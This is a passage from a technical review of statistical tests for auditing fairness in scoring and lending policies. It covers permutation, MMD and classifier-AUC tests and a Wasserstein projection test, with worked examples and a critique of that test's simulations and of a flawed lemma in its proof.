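Shuffling can mislead when the hypothesis concerns only one feature of the distributions, such as their averages. Suppose 900 people in group 0 have scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 100 people in group 1 have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.3. Most of the noise in the observed gap comes from group 1. Shuffling spreads group 1's widely scattered scores over both groups and so underestimates that noise. As a result, a test at the 5% level would reject equal averages about 36% of the time.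 *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) therefore divides the statistic by its estimated standard error in the original data and in every shuffle.

A permutation test can't show that the MMD is below a tolerance either, because shuffled groups are identical rather than ε apart. Liu and Gandy propose two tests for this. One treats the squared MMD in the sample as normally distributed around its true value. The other uses the triangle inequality. Write *P̂*₀ and *P̂*₁ for the distributions in the sample. Then

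$$\mathrm{MMD}(P_1,P_0) \le \mathrm{MMD}(P_1,\hat P_1) + \mathrm{MMD}(\hat P_1,\hat P_0) + \mathrm{MMD}(\hat P_0,P_0) .$$

The first and last terms are the sampling errors in the two groups. The auditor estimates their likely size with a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling each group with replacement and measuring the MMD between the resample and the original sample. The auditor concludes that the policy complies if the observed MMD plus the 95th percentile of the sum of the two errors is below the tolerance.

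In experiments on simulated data and images of handwritten digits, the normal version declared compliance too often when the true MMD was at the limit. The normal approximation becomes inaccurate when the true MMD is close to zero, as it is at a strict fairness limit. The bootstrap version kept false declarations of compliance under control, but was less likely to detect compliance when groups did comply.

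It is so conservative that identical groups can fail when the samples are small. Suppose the tolerance is 0.066, as suggested earlier, and two identical groups have scores like those of all the lender's applicants. With 1,000 people from each group, the observed MMD would have to be below about 0.01 to pass, but it would average about 0.02. With 10,000 from each, it could be as large as 0.05, and the groups would almost always pass.

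If nobody has set a tolerance, Liu and Gandy also suggest using the smallest value at which identical groups would pass with a given probability, such as 80%. This seems a bad idea for fairness audits, because the less data the lender provides, the more disparity the test allows. With 100 people from each of the lender's groups, the tolerance would be about 0.3, and the lender's actual MMD of 0.263 would count as acceptable.

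### Training a classifier to tell the groups apart

Another kind of test measures how well a classifier can predict people's group from their scores. The auditor trains the classifier on half of the sample, then applies it to the other half. The test statistic is the area under the classifier's ROC curve (AUC), which is the fraction of pairs, one person from each group, in which the classifier rates the member of group 1 as more likely to belong to group 1, with ties counted as half. If the groups have the same score distribution, the AUC is 0.5 on average for any classifier.

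Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, used the AUC to test for exact demographic parity. Their test needs neither shuffling nor groups of equal size, unlike earlier tests based on the classifier's accuracy. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) finds in a simulation that the AUC, combined with a rank test that allows the groups to have different spreads, detects differences more often than accuracy does.

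Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, add a tolerance. They designed their test to check whether a model's predicted probabilities match real outcomes, so their two samples contain real labels and labels drawn from the model. With the sample split in half, the same statistic can compare two groups of people. The best possible classifier ranks scores by how much more common they are in group 1 than in group 0. Its AUC is tied to total variation:

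$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV} \le \mathrm{AUC} - \tfrac12 \le \mathrm{TV} .$$

Chen and Lei give the bounds as a quarter and a half of total variation, which is correct if total variation runs from 0 to 2. For the three-score lender, the best AUC is 0.63, which is 0.13 above the chance level of 0.5 and falls between the bounds of 0.10 and 0.20.

No classifier has a higher AUC than the best one, so if any classifier's AUC is high, total variation must be high. The auditor rejects "TV is at most ε" if the AUC exceeds 0.5 + ε by more than 1.645 standard errors. Chen and Lei suggest reporting the largest ε that the test rejects instead of the result for a single ε. If an auditor tests the lender's classifier on 500 people from each group and finds an AUC of 0.63, the standard error is about 0.016, so total variation is at least 0.10 with 95% confidence. The true value is 0.20, so the bound is valid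 but loose.

This test can show a violation but never compliance, because a poor classifier can also produce a low AUC. One cannot expect more from a test of total variation without binning or other assumptions.

Training a classifier is useful even when each person has just one score, because ranking people by the score itself can miss differences in the middle of the distribution. In the earlier example of a lender that markets expensive loans to people who score 0.5, 40% of one group and 20% of the other have that score, and the rest of each group is split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. Ranking by score gives an AUC of exactly 0.5, while a classifier that learns to treat 0.5 as a sign of the first group gives 0.6.

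Mougan and colleagues give the classifier each feature's contribution to each person's score, rather than just the score. They calculate the contributions with Shapley values, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. Suppose a model adds two features, and the only difference between two groups is that the features' distributions are swapped. The totals have the same distribution in both groups, so the model satisfies strong demographic parity, but the classifier can still distinguish the groups by the features' contributions. Mougan and colleagues consider this unequal treatment. That term seems too strong, since the model applies the same formula to everyone, but an auditor can still use the test to find which features to examine.

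### Projecting the sample onto fair populations

The tests so far cover only fairness, but Chen and colleagues test fairness and utility together. Their hypothesis is that the policy's disparity is at most ε and its average utility is at least *r*. Rejecting it shows the policy fails at least one of these requirements.

As before, π₁(*x*) and π₀(*x*) are the probabilities of treatment for someone with features *x* under the rules for group 1 and group 0. The auditor treats both rules as known and the population as uncertain. *M*(*x*) is the expected utility for people with features *x*, averaged over the two groups and over treatment and no treatment. A population *Q* complies if

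$$\mathbb{E}_Q[M(X)] \ge r \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 \big|Q(\pi_1(X)>\tau)-Q(\pi_0(X)>\tau)\big|\,d\tau \le \varepsilon .$$

The integral is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions of treatment probabilities. The test statistic is *N* times the smallest mean squared distance that the features of the *N* people in the sample must move to produce a compliant population. It is zero if the sample already complies.

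To find this distance, Chen and colleagues solve the dual problem:

$$\sup_{\lambda,\alpha\ge 0}\ \lambda r - \alpha\varepsilon + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \min_x\Big\{\|x-X_i\|^2 + \alpha\,|\pi_1(x)-\pi_0(x)| - \lambda M(x)\Big\} .$$

Here α is the penalty on disparity and λ is the reward for utility. When both are fixed, the problem splits into one small problem per person: find the features that best balance the cost of moving against the penalty and the reward.

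Convexity makes the dual value equal the actual distance. The original problem minimizes over populations, using the worst dual variables for each one, and the dual reverses the order. A minimax theorem allows this reversal because the objective is linear in the dual variables and convex in the population, the latter because the disparity is convex in *Q*. Without convexity, the dual would still give a lower bound on the distance, but a test based on it could miss violations. The other convex criteria that Chen and colleagues list, based on total variation, KL divergence and integral probability metrics, allow the same reversal, but each would need its own critical value.

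Suppose a single feature *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two rules are 0.6*x* and 0.4*x*, and there is no utility requirement. The disparity is 0.2 times the average of *x*, or 0.10. To meet a tolerance of 0.09, the average of *x* must fall from 0.50 to 0.45. The smallest change that achieves this moves nearly everyone down by about 0.05, a mean squared distance of about 0.0025. With 1,000 people, the statistic is 2.5. If the true disparity were exactly at the limit, the statistic would exceed 0.23 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects.

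In general, when only the fairness limit matters and the violation is small, the statistic is approximately

$$\frac{N\,(\text{disparity}-\varepsilon)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla(\pi_1-\pi_0)(X)\|^2} .$$

The denominator measures how quickly the difference between the rules changes as people move. The critical value has the same denominator, so the denominators cancel. The test therefore only checks whether the average of |π₁(*X*) − π₀(*X*)| is more than 1.645 standard errors above ε, which can be done without a projection. The projection is useful when both requirements matter, because it puts shortfalls in utility and excesses in disparity on one scale.

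With both requirements, Chen and colleagues try to bound the statistic rather than find its exact distribution. They derive a random variable that is meant to be at least as large as the statistic, and use its 95th percentile as the critical value. In large samples, the test should then reject compliant policies at most 5% of the time. But their formula sets the variable to zero unless chance lowers utility and raises disparity in the same sample. If utility is comfortably above *r*, a disparity that is high by chance is enough to make the statistic positive. The critical value can therefore be too low, and the test can reject compliant policies more than 5% of the time.

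### A pricing simulation and three datasets

Chen and colleagues first tried the test on simulated pricing policies. Each customer has a click rate *x*, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A policy gives a volatile pricing treatment to younger customers with probability θ*x* and to older ones with probability (1 − θ)*x*, with θ between 0.55 and 0.90. Without the treatment, expected utility is 0.8 + 0.7*x* for an older customer and 0.5 + 0.5*x* for a younger one. The treatment adds 0.5 for older customers and 1 for younger ones.

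In one series of runs, the study fixed ε at 0.01 and raised the utility requirement *r* from 1.2 to 2.8, and the test statistic rose while the critical value fell. But by the study's own formulas, no population could meet both the disparity tolerance and the utility requirement in any of these runs. Even for the mildest policy, with θ = 0.55, the disparity is a tenth of the average click rate, so a tolerance of 0.01 requires an average click rate of at most 0.1. Average utility is then at most about 0.9, well below 1.2. The two highest values of *r* even exceed 2, the maximum expected utility for any customer. Because no population complies, the true distance is infinite, so the study's finite statistics can't be measuring it.

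In a second series, they raised ε from 0.01 to 0.05, and the test then rejected only policies with larger values of θ. They describe the policies as "deemed fairer". But the true disparity, θ − 0.5, ranges from 0.05 for the mildest policy to 0.40 for the most extreme. Every policy in the series therefore violates every tolerance below 0.05, and at those tolerances each policy the test failed to reject on fairness grounds was a missed violation.

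The researchers then applied the test to three real datasets:

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Sensitive attribute | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant reoffends within two years | Sex | Logistic regression |
| Arrhythmia, 452 patients | Whether a patient has an abnormal heart rhythm | Gender | Logistic regression |
| Drug, 1,885 people | Whether a person has ever used cannabis | Ethnicity, Black or other | Support vector machine |

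Here the "treatment" is the classifier's prediction, and utility is whether the prediction is correct. Regularisation is a penalty that pulls a model's weights towards zero, which makes its predictions for different people more alike. Stronger regularisation led to fewer rejections, with a trade-off against accuracy.

The result is plausible, since a model that gives everyone the same score has no disparity. But stronger regularisation also raised the critical value, which makes the test reject less often even if disparity stays the same. The datasets also make the utility part of the test easier, because they record the true answer for everyone and the auditor can check whether either prediction would have been correct. A lender doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and would have to estimate this from the applicants it approved.

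### Which criterion the test checks

The hypothesis limits a Wasserstein-1 distance, whereas the dual formula contains the average of |π₁(*X*) − π₀(*X*)|. Chen and colleagues treat the two as equal based on Lemma A.3, but the average is only an upper bound on the distance, as the rules π₁(*x*) = *x* and π₀(*x*) = 1 − *x* showed earlier. If *X* is uniform between 0 and 1, the distance for these rules is 0 and the average is 0.5. With a large enough sample, the test would reject this policy at any tolerance below 0.5, even though it meets the stated criterion exactly.

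The proof misapplies Kantorovich duality, which expresses the distance through two functions *a* and *b* that satisfy *a*(*z*) + *b*(*z*′) ≤ |*z* − *z*′|. The proof assumes that the best pair of functions gives equality for almost all *z* and *z*′, but equality holds only for scores that the optimal rearrangement matches with each other. If equality held everywhere, *a*(0) + *b*(0) and *a*(1) + *b*(1) would both be 0, while *a*(0) + *b*(1) and *a*(1) + *b*(0) would both be 1, so the same four numbers would add up to both 0 and 2.

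Because the test uses the average, it limits how far the two rules differ person by person, which is stricter than the stated criterion. Some auditors may prefer the stricter criterion. In the example, a person with *x* = 0.9 has a 90% chance of treatment in group 1 and a 10% chance in group 0, and many people would object to that even though the two distributions match. But the stricter criterion concerns individuals, so it is closer to requiring that similar people receive similar treatment than to demographic parity.

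The two quantities are equal when one rule gives everyone at least as high a probability as the other. This is true in the pricing simulation and for a logistic regression that includes group as an ordinary feature, because the group coefficient shifts everyone's score in the same direction. The mistake therefore probably did little harm in the experiments. But in these cases both quantities equal the gap between the two rules' average treatment probabilities, so the experiments don't test how well the method compares whole distributions.

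The test's second limit is that it applies both rules to one common population, while Rychener and colleagues and most other researchers compare the actual members of each group. The test therefore finds no disparity when a lender applies one rule to everyone, even if the groups' features differ so much that their approval rates are 50 percentage points apart.

The projection test can also find a disparity when demographic parity holds. Suppose *x* is uniform between 0 and 1 in group 0 and between 0 and 0.5 in group 1, and a lender corrects for this by approving people with probability *x* in group 0 and 2*x* in group 1, capped at 1. Approval probabilities are then uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups, so strong demographic parity holds. If the groups are equally large, the projection test finds a disparity of 0.25. An auditor who uses it to check demographic parity could therefore get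 both false negatives and false positives.

A corrected test would move the features of each group's members separately, with the group shares fixed. The criterion would still be convex, so the change of order would still work, but the dual would need a test function ψ as well as the two prices:

$$\sup_{\lambda,\alpha\ge0,\ \psi}\ \lambda r-\alpha\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\min_x\Big\{\|x-X_i\|^2+\alpha\,c_i\,\psi\big(\pi_{g_i}(x)\big)-\lambda M_{g_i}(x)\Big\} .$$

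Here *g*ᵢ is the group of person *i*, *M*ᵍ is the expected utility for members of group *g*, and ψ changes by at most one unit per unit of score. The factor *c*ᵢ is 1/*s*₁ for members of group 1 and −1/*s*₀ for members of group 0, where *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the group shares. These are the same adjustments as in the best randomised policy, but they change people's features instead of their decisions.

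The corrected dual is harder to solve because the auditor has to search over functions as well as two numbers. The auditor would also have to derive a new critical value. In either version, the minimisation for each person can also be difficult. If the scoring rule is a neural network, the search may find only a local minimum, which makes the estimated distance too large and can lead the auditor to reject a compliant policy.
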